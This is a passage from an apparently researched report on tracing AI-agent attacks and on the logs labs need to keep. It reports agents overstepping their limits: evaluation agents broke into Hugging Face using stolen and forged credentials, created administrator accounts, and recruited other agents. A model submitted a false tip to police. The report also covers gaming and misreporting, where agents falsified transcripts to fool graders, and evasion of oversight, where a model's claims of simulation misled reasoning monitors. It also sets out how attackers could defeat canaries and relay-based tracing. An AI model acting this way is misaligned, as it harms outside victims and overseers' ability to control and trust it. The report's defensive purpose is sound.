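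As with RAINBOW's tests, finding no false matches doesn't prove that the rate is zero. It could still be about 1 in 2,300, which would give two or three false matches in the invented search of 6,000 sessions.

Only the hacking experiment used an agent carrying out a task of its own. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B and tried three times to break into each of 15 purpose-built websites to find a hidden code. The researchers put random identifiers, or canaries, in places such as file names, page text and form fields, then added a filter that looked for them and tried to remove them before the model saw them.

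With the filter on, 77% of canaries in file names still reached the model, compared with 70% in visible text and 50% in hidden form fields. The filter also reduced the number of attempts in which the agent solved the challenge from 23 of 45 to only 4.

### Why filtering is costly

This result supports the main argument for canaries. An operator who suspects a trap can remove suspicious content, but the agent may need that content. For example, an agent exploring a machine needs file names, and it can't open a file if a filter has removed or changed the name.

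The secret choice of canaries makes filtering harder still. Suppose the pool contains 50 possible canaries. The authority plants 25 of them and requires 18 for a match, so the operator has to remove at least eight of the planted ones. An operator who knows the whole pool but not the selection, and removes eight items, escapes only if all eight were planted. The chance of that is about 0.2%. (Chocron and colleagues give 0.38%, using an approximate formula.)

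The protection weakens quickly if the operator can remove more items without disrupting the agent. With 15 of the 50 items removed, the chance of escape is exactly half. The authority could require fewer surviving canaries, but unrelated sessions would then match more often. The method therefore depends on the agent needing most of the items in the pool.

The evidence for this is mixed. The filter that searched for exact text ruined the agent's performance, but the one that rewrote pages to remove meaning-based canaries only reduced its success rate from 42% to 31%, a difference that could be chance in 45 attempts. The search still found every session, so rewriting didn't help the operator here. But the agent and its challenges were fairly simple, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and few filters. A stronger model might be better at identifying what the agent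 doesn't need from a page.

### What happens when the agent works through hijacked machines?

A canary on D has to travel back through C and B to A, where the agent's harness sends it to the provider in a model call. C and B can delay the data, re-encrypt it, split it into different packets or mix it with dummy traffic. The provider's search still works if the text is readable when it reaches the model. A ten-minute delay could force an investigator to collect twelve days of packets for a counting test, but it shifts the period the provider has to search by only ten minutes.

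The same reasoning applies to a stored relay, though the authority may not know which period to search. Suppose a script on C reads a canary on D at 10:02 and uploads it to a storage account, and a run collects it at 13:30. The hook on D recorded 10:02, so searching the minute around that time finds nothing. The search has to cover about three and a half hours, or 12.6 million calls at the invented provider. A canary with a one-in-a-million chance of matching an unrelated call would give about 13 false matches, but a long random identifier would still give practically none.

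In a stored relay, the search also finds whichever run read the results. That may be a different run from the one that gave the commands, as it was at Hugging Face. Both runs could still belong to the same account, which is the link the authority is looking for.

Chocron and colleagues didn't test tracing through hijacked machines. Their hacking agent contacted the challenge websites directly, and their other experiments used generated conversations and saved web pages. They also say they didn't fully test canaries that an authority has to plant in advance when the agent's next move is uncertain. The claim that canaries survive hijacked relays is an inference from how relays work, though a fairly safe one for exact text sent through a live relay.

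The inference fails if the content never reaches the model. A script on C could search D's files and return only "three passwords found". An agent could also copy a compressed archive from D without opening it. The canary inside would then be useless, but a distinctive archive name might still appear in the logs, because the agent had to specify which file to copy.

### When a search finds nothing

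If the search finds nothing, one of the provider's customers may still have been responsible. The provider may already have deleted the relevant logs, or the agent may have read the canary outside the period searched.

The operator may also have run the model privately, and then no provider has any logs. An attacker who does this gives up less capability than before. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed.

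Using several hosted models also makes the search harder, because the authority has to ask every provider the agent might have used. An operator might have one company's model read files and another's plan the attack, so a search would find the first account and miss the second. If a campaign uses many accounts, investigators have to combine the results of several searches, which Chocron and colleagues leave to future work.

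The method also assumes that providers are honest. Chocron and colleagues expect a provider to search properly and keep the investigation secret from the operator, because a provider that doesn't could face legal trouble and lose its reputation. That seems reasonable for a large company dealing with police in its own country, but less convincing for a small hosting company abroad or a laboratory whose own agents may be responsible.

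Even a successful search may lead to an intermediary. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on marking agents' activity logs, describes resellers that license a developer's agent and offer it to customers as their own. If the reseller uses one account for all its customers, the provider can identify only the reseller, which then has to search its own records. The account could also be stolen, as in the OALABS case.

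### Could agents carry identification instead?

Searching logs would often be unnecessary if agents identified themselves. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare this with cars, whose number plates are linked to people through a registry. They propose two related tools. Identity binding checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent and can hold other information, such as which safety checks it has passed.

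An AI agent's ID doesn't have to show the owner's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could let only authorised parties look up the owner's identity, for example for legal action, or reveal only that a real person is responsible.

A draft internet standard shows how part of this could work. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for agents to sign their web requests:

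1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The signature is part of the request, so it can survive forwarding. If C passed on a signed request unchanged, D could tell whose key signed it, even though the source address belonged to C. Checking the signature would be much quicker than tracing packets or searching logs. The owner of a website overwhelmed by a badly configured price-monitoring agent could complain to the agent's provider straight away.

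An intruder can leave the signature out. Meunier and Major say that signing is the client's choice and that their protocol is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. An agent can also switch to another web address. A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed the request, but it doesn't identify the agent's operator or show that the agent is harmless.

A signature can also point to the wrong party. In its simplest form, it covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the request. Until the signature expires, anyone who sees the signed request can copy the signature onto a different request to the same website. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signers can reduce this risk by signing more of the request.

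Other proposals try to establish who is behind the key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that ordinary keys can't confirm who the operator is or whether the agent's code has been changed. Its system checks the operator's biometric data, such as a fingerprint or face, and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran. That would make a stolen key less useful, but the agent still has to present the proof.

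Linking an action to a person may also fail to identify which agent took it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a national identity system for agents in China that verifies each person once and lets them link agents to that identity. An agent that starts helpers can share its key with them, which makes their signed actions look identical to its own. Investigators can then trace an action to the group but not to the helper responsible, as with OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential.

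None of these credentials can show why an agent acted. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agent identity, finds that the standards can't verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. If an instruction on a web page takes over an honest company's agent, the agent will still sign its requests correctly.

Wider use of agent IDs could pressure operators to identify their agents. In the Chinese proposal, linking an agent to a person is voluntary under current law, but services could refuse agents without a credential. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them. This pressure works on an agent booking a flight, but not on one logging in to D with a stolen password, because the password is all it needs.

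Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale. They listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the unsolved problems.

Providers could also put a hidden mark in what the model writes. This watermark needs no cooperation from the agent, but Chocron and colleagues argue that at best it identifies the model, not the account. *TRACE* adds that ordinary text watermarks suit agents badly, because most of the marked words disappear when software turns the model's output into tool calls. It instead marks the pattern of the agent's decisions, so that a developer can recognise its agent from an activity log even if a reseller has altered the log. A victim such as D seldom has that log. A canary has the advantage of travelling from the victim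 to the provider, where it enters records already linked to an account.

### Who could misuse the search?

A system that can identify an attacker from something an agent read can identify other people in the same way. Someone could put a unique sentence on a web page about a protest or a leaked document, then ask providers to identify the users whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues recognise that unrestricted tracing could help people unmask, surveil or retaliate against operators whose agents have done no harm.

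They propose several safeguards:

- Only registered authorities with a legitimate role could request a search.
- Providers would verify each request and keep a record that others could audit.
- Clear policies and legal procedures would govern requests.
- Providers would review each case before revealing an identity or acting against an account.

The method is more private than requiring every agent to carry a credential, because operators don't have to register with a new system or show an identity wherever their agents go. The provider itself can also contact the operator. If the agent was misconfigured, this may be all the victim needs, and the authority never has to learn the operator's name.

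However, each search covers many people uninvolved in the attack. In the worked example, the provider checks 6,000 sessions to find one, and the others might contain medical questions or a company's private code. An automatic search for a long random identifier reveals very little about those other sessions. A classifier that wrongly matches 1% of them intrudes much more, because staff may then read 60 sessions from innocent customers. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that broad tracking of AI use could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and other activity.

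An attacker could also use a canary to frame an innocent operator. If they recognised one on D, they could copy it to a public web page, where other people's agents would read it and pass it to their own providers. Planting several canaries would help only if the attacker failed to copy enough of them. Comparing the session's commands with D's records would be a better defence, since an agent that had only read the web page would not have written the commands used in the attack.

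The safeguards depend heavily on the provider's review, but the provider has only the authority's account of the harm. Chocron and colleagues would allow a commercial company to be that authority. A provider could ask for evidence of the break-in, such as the commands and times recorded on D, before searching. It could then refuse a request that shows only that an agent read a page.

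## What must an AI lab record in advance?

Like a provider, an AI lab tracing its own agents can search only the logs it has kept. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July 2026, more than a week after the runs behind the Hugging Face break-in had started. By then, OpenAI could not add anything the runs' logs had left out.

### What each record proves

The table shows which of the four links each record helps to prove. The links are origin (the traffic began at machine A), run, model and party (the account or laboratory responsible).

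| Record | Links it supports | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, including unreleased ones | Model | The laboratory knows which run acted but not which model was behind it |
| Run identifier, and the run that started it | Run | A helper's actions look unconnected to the agent that gave it the task |
| Account or staff owner | Party | Nobody knows whom to ask, or who can stop the run |
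| Model inputs and outputs | Model, party | Nobody can show what the model read or decided |
| Tool calls and results | Run, model | The model's choices are hard to separate from what its software did |
| Outgoing connections | Origin, run | The laboratory can't check a victim's report against its own traffic |
| Credentials issued | Run | A forged or borrowed credential looks like a genuine one |
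| File hashes | Run | A script that attacks hours later has no link to the run that wrote it |
| Synchronised times | All four | Investigators can't tell which of many similar events match |

The names that agents give themselves can't replace run identifiers. Wijk and colleagues reviewed the July attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They kept seeing the name PHASEONE in the agents' messages and thought it was a stage of some project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had used versions of it. The reviewers also worked with reconstructed message times, which they warn may contain small errors.

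Recording which run started another is easy when an agent launches helpers through an official tool, as OpenAI's models can. But in July one of the PHASEONE agents sent hundreds of assignments to agents it had not started, and many of those agents passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work that led back to this agent. A record of which run started which would have missed all of these links. To trace them, a lab also has to log which run wrote each file or message in shared storage and which runs read it.

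### One request, from the victim's log to the model

Suppose D's owner finds that someone downloaded a customer list at 14:03:22 UTC. The agent responsible reached the internet through its laboratory's proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. With complete records, investigators could follow this invented trail:

| Whose record | What it contains | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
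| D | At 14:03:22, C downloads the list from port 50122 | C |
| C | A forwarding program opened port 50122 for a request from address A, port 41870 | The laboratory |
| Laboratory's gateway | At 14:03:21, the proxy connected to C from port 41870 | The proxy |
| Proxy | Port 41870 carried a request from container 212, using a credential issued only to run 5521 | The run |
| Harness | Run 5521 made tool call T-17, which sent the request | The tool call |
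| Model server | Call M-903 to model version X-12 produced T-17 | The model |
| Run register | Run 5490 started run 5521 for a security test owned by a named researcher | The responsible team |

Each entry shares a value with the next, so investigators can link them without guessing. Only one of the seven records belongs to a stranger, the owner of C. If C kept no logs, D's owner could give the laboratory C's address, and the laboratory could search its gateway log for connections to C at around 14:03. This search would fail if the traffic reached C through B, because the gateway would have recorded only B's address.

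### Where the trail breaks

Suppose 400 runs share one credential, as OpenAI's research workloads did, and the proxy doesn't log which container sent each request. If each run makes a request every 20 seconds on average, the proxy handles 20 requests a second. About 20 requests could then be the one being traced if the proxy's and gateway's clocks agree to within half a second, and about 200 if the clocks may be five seconds apart.

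The investigator can narrow these down by searching the tool calls for C's address or the name of the downloaded file. That should work if the model wrote the address itself, but not if it ran a script that took addresses from a list.

Giving each run its own credential doesn't help if the proxy drops the credential, because every request then appears to come from the proxy. Port numbers may not separate the runs either, because a proxy can send several runs' requests over one connection. The proxy therefore has to log the incoming and outgoing sides of each request together, which it can do without revealing the run's identifier to outside websites.

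Caches, which keep copies of files for reuse, create another gap in the records. If the proxy fetches a file for one run and later gives the copy to fifty others, the gateway records only the first request. A lab therefore has to log reads from the cache as well. The agents that found a signing key in Artifactory's storage on 19 July were reading from such a cache.

A run's credential is most useful as evidence if the lab issues it when the run starts, makes it work only from that run's container, and cancels it when the run ends. If the credential turns up in a different container, one run has probably passed it to another.

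The lab also needs a list of every credential it has issued. According to OpenAI, the agents that found the signing key used it to make their own administrator credential. Artifactory accepted it as genuine, but it would have been missing from a list of the credentials OpenAI had issued. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### Why internal runs need the same records as customers' runs

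An AI lab has to identify its customers to bill them, but it has no such reason to identify an internal run, and researchers find shared credentials convenient. This may partly explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker oversight of internal testing.

OpenAI already had automated monitors reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working, but it had focused more on internal coding than on research workloads. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide security drive earlier in the year missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

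Internal runs may need tracing most. Labs test models' hacking ability with safeguards switched off, and outsiders can't recognise an unreleased model from its behaviour. There are also too many runs for anyone to remember. For example, OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents.

A lab needs these records for training runs too. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload at OpenAI used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there, along with a small application that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. An investigator who couldn't tell the two workloads apart might have dated the attack more than six weeks too early.

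When an outside company runs a test, the lab and the company may each hold part of the evidence. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment had been misconfigured and was connected to the internet. Anthropic had the transcripts, but the open connection was in the partner's environment. Anthropic now asks such partners to monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the test. A contract could also specify how long the partner keeps its network logs and how quickly the lab can get them.

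### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's August report lists its new monitoring measures under the heading "Changes made", although many were unfinished. The report also lists two earlier steps that affect attribution.

| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove the shared Artifactory credential from new research workloads | Done on 5–6 July |
| Remove Artifactory from the environment where research agents run | Done |
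| Monitor chains of thought in frontier models' training, evaluations and internal coding | In place |
| Extend this to every workload in which a model has tools | Under way |
| Page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In place |
| Monitor credentials, networks and control systems consistently across research | Under way |
| Add sensors to host machines | Under way |
| Add tripwires and automatic checks that monitoring works | Under way |
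| Stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task | In development |
| Stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |

The list doesn't mention a separate credential for each run. Consistent monitoring of credentials and networks would probably help attribution most, and OpenAI was still setting it up.

OpenAI says its new chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but its staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses this problem more directly, because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

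Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic tested some on its own incidents, and they missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which convinced the monitors that no real harm was taking place. A log of outgoing connections would have shown that the model was on the real internet.

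### Making a log hard to falsify

Agents in the July incident also tried to falsify the records of their own runs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though always on a small scale. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

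Both investigations found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scoring, and OpenAI saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. July was therefore a weak test of how well logs work against an agent that is trying to avoid identification. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions, is fairly reassuring. In five of its 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent managed to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs.

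A lab can protect its logs by sending each entry straight to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. The software that sends the entries has to run outside the agent's container and use a credential that no agent can reach. Agents shouldn't be able to read the stored logs either, since a record of an attack may contain stolen passwords.

Someone who took control of the storage could still rewrite it. Chained hashes make this detectable, because the code for each entry depends on the code before it:

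code for this entry = hash(code for the previous entry + this entry)

Suppose four entries have the codes 7c1e, b04d, 19fa and e263. (Real codes are much longer.) If someone changes the second entry, its code will no longer be b04d, and the third and fourth codes will change too. Anyone who recalculates the chain can see that the codes stop matching at the second entry.

An intruder with full control could recalculate all the codes after making the change. The laboratory can detect this by sending the latest code to an independent auditor, say once a minute. If the auditor received e263 at 14:04 and the log now gives a different code for that entry, someone has altered the log. The laboratory would still need a full independent copy of the log to recover the original entry.

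An intruder can still tamper with entries made since the last code was sent, or stop new ones from being written. Numbering the entries and having each machine report regularly makes gaps easier to notice. A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. To detect those, the lab needs to compare the transcript with a second record kept somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as the gateway's list of connections.

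### What Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found more transcripts of evaluations with internet access that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth break-in, from January.

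Anthropic still had the transcripts of the January runs but had not realised that those runs could reach the internet. A log of actual outgoing connections could have identified the runs immediately, whereas a record of the intended settings would not have helped, because the access was a mistake.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

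There were less serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

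Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic has notified. When an agent uses a shortened link, the connection log should record the website it leads to as well as the address the agent requested. Otherwise, investigators will see only the link-shortening service.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic noticed two months later and has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

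*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model posed as a person who might know something about the case, and that the police complained that they weren't told for months. The police had little reason to suspect an AI model. Anthropic made the connection only after it decided to search its own records.

### How long to keep the records

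If both labs had deleted their logs after 30 days, OpenAI could still have traced the Hugging Face attack, because it linked the attack to its agents within two weeks. But Anthropic would have lost its records of the false tip and the January break-in.

Storing text is cheap. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged 200 kilobytes each, they would take up about 96 terabytes and cost less than $2,000 a month to store, at $20 per terabyte a month. Even at 10 megabytes each, they would cost about $96,000 a month, which is little for a leading laboratory. Recording every packet is much harder. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second would produce 108 terabytes a day, so laboratories can usually keep only a list of connections.

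Examining the records can cost far more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free AI credits to examine around 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and to run some experiments. At that rate, about $300 per transcript, Anthropic's review of 9.2 million transcripts would have cost nearly $3 billion, so a search on that scale has to use much cheaper checks.

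Logs of internal test runs usually contain less private information than customers' logs, so a laboratory can reasonably keep them for longer. It could delete the text of customers' logs after a few weeks but keep the run identifiers, times and hashes.

A lab can delete recorded text without breaking a hash chain if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's hash in the chain. Someone could still guess a short message and check the guess against the hash, so the lab should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and delete that number along with the text.

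Some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their prompts or the model's answers. The provider then can't run a canary search later, because it has no text to search. If the agreement allows the provider to keep account names and times, these records will show only that the account was active during the attack, as thousands of others may have been.

As a compromise, the customer could keep the text while the provider keeps a hash of each call. If investigators later needed the text, they could use the hash to check that the customer hadn't changed it. This would help an honest company whose agent had gone wrong, but an attacker could delete the text. A provider could limit that risk by offering these agreements only to customers whose identity it has checked.

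### How victims can reach the laboratory

Even complete records are of little use if a victim can't get anyone to search them. Internet registries list a contact for each block of addresses, but if the attack came through a stepping stone, that contact will be the stepping stone's internet provider rather than the lab. A lab therefore needs a public contact for suspected agent attacks, with staff who can search records of internal runs as well as customer accounts.

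The victim should be able to send the times of the attack, the addresses involved, and samples of the commands and files. When the lab receives a credible report, it should first pause deletion of any relevant logs, since they may expire while staff are still deciding whether the report is right.

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact three days before they compared evidence, but OpenAI asked only whether its own data was safe. If Hugging Face had sent the attacker's code and the addresses it used to every major laboratory on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the connection sooner. A shared reporting service could help, because a victim often won't know which laboratory to ask.

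### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most such systems. The delay matters little here because an agent taking a hacking test inside a lab is unlikely to count as high-risk.

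Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. That may exclude the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

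California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that only steals data may not qualify. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

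SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep logs that can link an outgoing request to a run. Its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab that discovers a January incident in August can still report it on time.

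## How strong must the combined evidence be?

Even with good records, an investigator may have several pieces of evidence about a run and no single conclusive one. Likelihood ratios are a way to combine them. For each finding, the investigator estimates how much more probable it is if this run was responsible than if it was not:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if this run was responsible ÷ probability of the finding if it was not

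A ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence against the run. A ratio of 1 makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts in the run's favour.

### One run among 10,000

In this invented case, a laboratory knows that one of its 10,000 runs attacked D, but not which one. The odds that any particular run was responsible start at 1 to 9,999. The attack used an unusual script, and the investigator finds the same script in one run's log. The responsible run's log would certainly contain it, and about 1 in 1,000 other runs' logs would contain it by chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000.

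new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9,999 × 1,000 ≈ 1 to 10

This gives the run about a 9% probability of being responsible. Counting gives the same answer. About ten innocent runs and the responsible one have the script, so each has about a 1 in 11 chance.

The gateway log then shows that this run connected to C in the minute of the attack. One in 1,000 unrelated runs would also have done so. If the two findings are independent, the odds rise to about 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

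That figure holds only if the responsible run is among the 10,000. Suppose instead that D's owner has written to every laboratory, and there is only a 1% chance that this one was involved. The same two findings then give a probability of 50%.

The probability also depends on the ratios, which someone has to estimate by checking unrelated runs. If 1 in 100 of those runs had the script instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability would fall from 99% to 91%.

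### Why copied evidence counts once

Suppose the second finding is a security alert that names the same run because the alerting software copied the name from the gateway log. If the gateway recorded the wrong run, the alert is wrong too. Once the investigator has seen the log entry, the alert is equally likely whether or not the run was responsible. Its ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 9%.

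Findings can also partly overlap. Agents in the July 2026 attack shared both stolen credentials and attack code on their message board, so a run that had one was more likely to have the other. Suppose ten innocent runs have a stolen password and five of those also have the attack script. Counting the responsible run, six runs have both, so a run whose log shows both has a 17% chance of being the responsible one. An investigator who treated the findings as independent would have calculated 99%.

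### Why a long chain is weaker than its links

Extra evidence for one conclusion makes it more certain, but an accusation usually needs several conclusions to be right at once. To name the party behind an attack that passed through B and C, an investigator might have to show that:

1. The connection controlling C came from B.
2. The connection controlling B came from A.
3. A particular run on A sent the commands.
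4. That run belonged to a particular account.
5. The account's owner was in control of it.

If each is 95% certain and the errors are independent, the whole chain is only 77% certain:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

To be 95% certain of a chain of five links, the investigator needs to be about 99% certain of each link. If the investigator is only 95% certain of each link, and one mistake could break several of them, such as a wrong clock that spoils the first two, certainty about the whole chain could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

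The combined evidence is stronger when the chain has fewer steps. A canary search leads from D to an account without identifying B or A, so the investigator needs only the match and proof that the owner was in control. If each is 95% certain, the combined certainty is about 90%.

### What HANSARD would allow investigators to claim

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, tries to stop investigators from claiming more than their evidence supports. It would record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks, using software the agents can't control. Numbered entries would reveal gaps. Every finding would then get one of four grades:

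| Grade | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps | What the log recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus replays that test what would have happened otherwise | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders in different organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

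The operator has to set up the recording before an incident, because without sealed records no finding can rise above E0, however thorough the later investigation. Sardianos and colleagues expect E1 to be the most common grade, and they warn that naming a party on E1 evidence leads to confident mistakes.

For E2, investigators replay the recorded events many times without one of the agents and see how often the harm still happens. This method can fail if the agents are interchangeable. Suppose two agents have the same stolen password and one of them downloads a customer list. If the replay leaves that agent out, the other may download the list instead, so neither agent seems to have mattered. An attacker could arrange this, and the paper's term for it is attribution laundering.

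HANSARD has two answers. The replay can hold the second agent to what it really did, which was nothing. Leaving out the first agent then prevents the theft, so the first agent counts as a cause. HANSARD also measures how far the harm came from the group:

ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) ÷ effect of removing all the agents

In this example, removing both agents always prevents the theft and removing either one alone never does, so ρ is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. If the theft had needed both agents, removing either would have prevented it, so ρ would be (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and shared their methods, so removing almost any one of them would probably have changed little.

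HANSARD is a proposed architecture, and Sardianos and colleagues have not built or tested any part of it. They don't know whether the recording would be practical in busy systems, and they say replays may be meaningless if a provider changes its model without notice. An honest operator that keeps spare agents for reliability would also look as if it were laundering responsibility.

The grades are useful as a warning but probably too strict for identification. Investigators can match records to show which account started a run, without replaying anything, but HANSARD would still require replays before they named the account's owner.

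### Identifying a run doesn't explain it

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. It is clear which system did this, but the cause could be poisoned training data, a false document in its database, a planted instruction, a model update or weak controls on payments. The firm using the assistant can check its logs and documents, but only the model's provider can check the training data.

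The July attack raised similar questions. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test's scorer worked, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 25 were following an assignment from another agent. An agent could have several motives, and the team had no time to check the labels closely. The test itself contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the required way.

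An agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its actions, so HANSARD treats it as something to explain rather than as testimony. Investigators could test an explanation by running the model again under different conditions, but OpenAI had blocked access to the main model. According to The Decoder (2026), METR wants companies to log incidents like this and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

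Legal responsibility is a separate question. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but a court would judge what people and companies could have foreseen and prevented. A proposed EU law would have let courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused the harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

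### Planted evidence and stolen accounts

The hostname of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records was strong evidence against coincidence, but it could not rule out a frame-up by itself. That requires evidence the framer couldn't have created, such as a matching entry in the laboratory's own sealed log.

Stolen accounts limit certainty in a similar way. Suppose 5% of the accounts that a provider links to attacks are stolen. A canary match, the times of the calls and the commands would all look the same whether the owner or a thief was using the account, so ten such findings would still leave a 5% chance that the owner is innocent. Only evidence that distinguishes the owner from a thief can change that figure, such as a login from a new place or a sudden change in the kind of work, as in the OALABS case.

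An agent using stolen credentials may also prefer the accounts that look most reputable. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent chose a stolen Hugging Face credential because its owner's account looked well established and was more likely to get access to a dataset.

A wrongly accused developer could lose an account or a job, or have the police take their computers. A foreign government may retaliate if it is wrongly accused. Meanwhile, the real attacker stays free, and the logs that could have identified them may expire. If investigators accused someone whenever they had a chain that was 77% certain, nearly one in four accusations would be wrong.

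### How certain is certain enough?

The answer depends on what the investigator wants to do. Acting makes sense when the probability of being right is higher than this threshold:

threshold = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose pausing an innocent run wastes $1,000 of work and leaving a guilty one running causes $99,000 of damage. The threshold for pausing a run is then a 1% probability of guilt, so the laboratory should pause all 11 runs that had the unusual script, although ten are probably innocent. If a false public accusation is 99 times as harmful as failing to make a true one, the threshold for accusing is 99%. Even the run with two independent findings only just reaches that threshold.

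| Decision | Certainty needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn someone privately | Low | They can check the warning, and replacing a password is cheap |
| Pause a run | Low | The run can usually continue later |
| End a run or close an account | Moderate to high | An innocent user may lose work or income |
| Accuse someone publicly | Very high, with theft and framing considered | A correction may not undo the damage |
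| Win a civil case | More likely than not, in the US and England | The court also has to find a legal duty or wrong |
| Win a criminal case | Beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecution usually has to prove what a person knew or intended |

In July, both OpenAI's warning about the stolen credentials and Hugging Face's report to the police came before either company knew who was responsible.

Courts also ask whether the evidence is reliable. Sardianos and colleagues point out that US courts may consider a method's error rate and that defendants often can't inspect the private systems that produced the evidence against them. Both would be problems for a case built on a provider's logs, especially since researchers have tested few of the tracing methods on real attacks by agents.

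### Who checked OpenAI's account?

After the July attack, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about its own agents. It let three outside researchers examine some of it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment except free AI credits.

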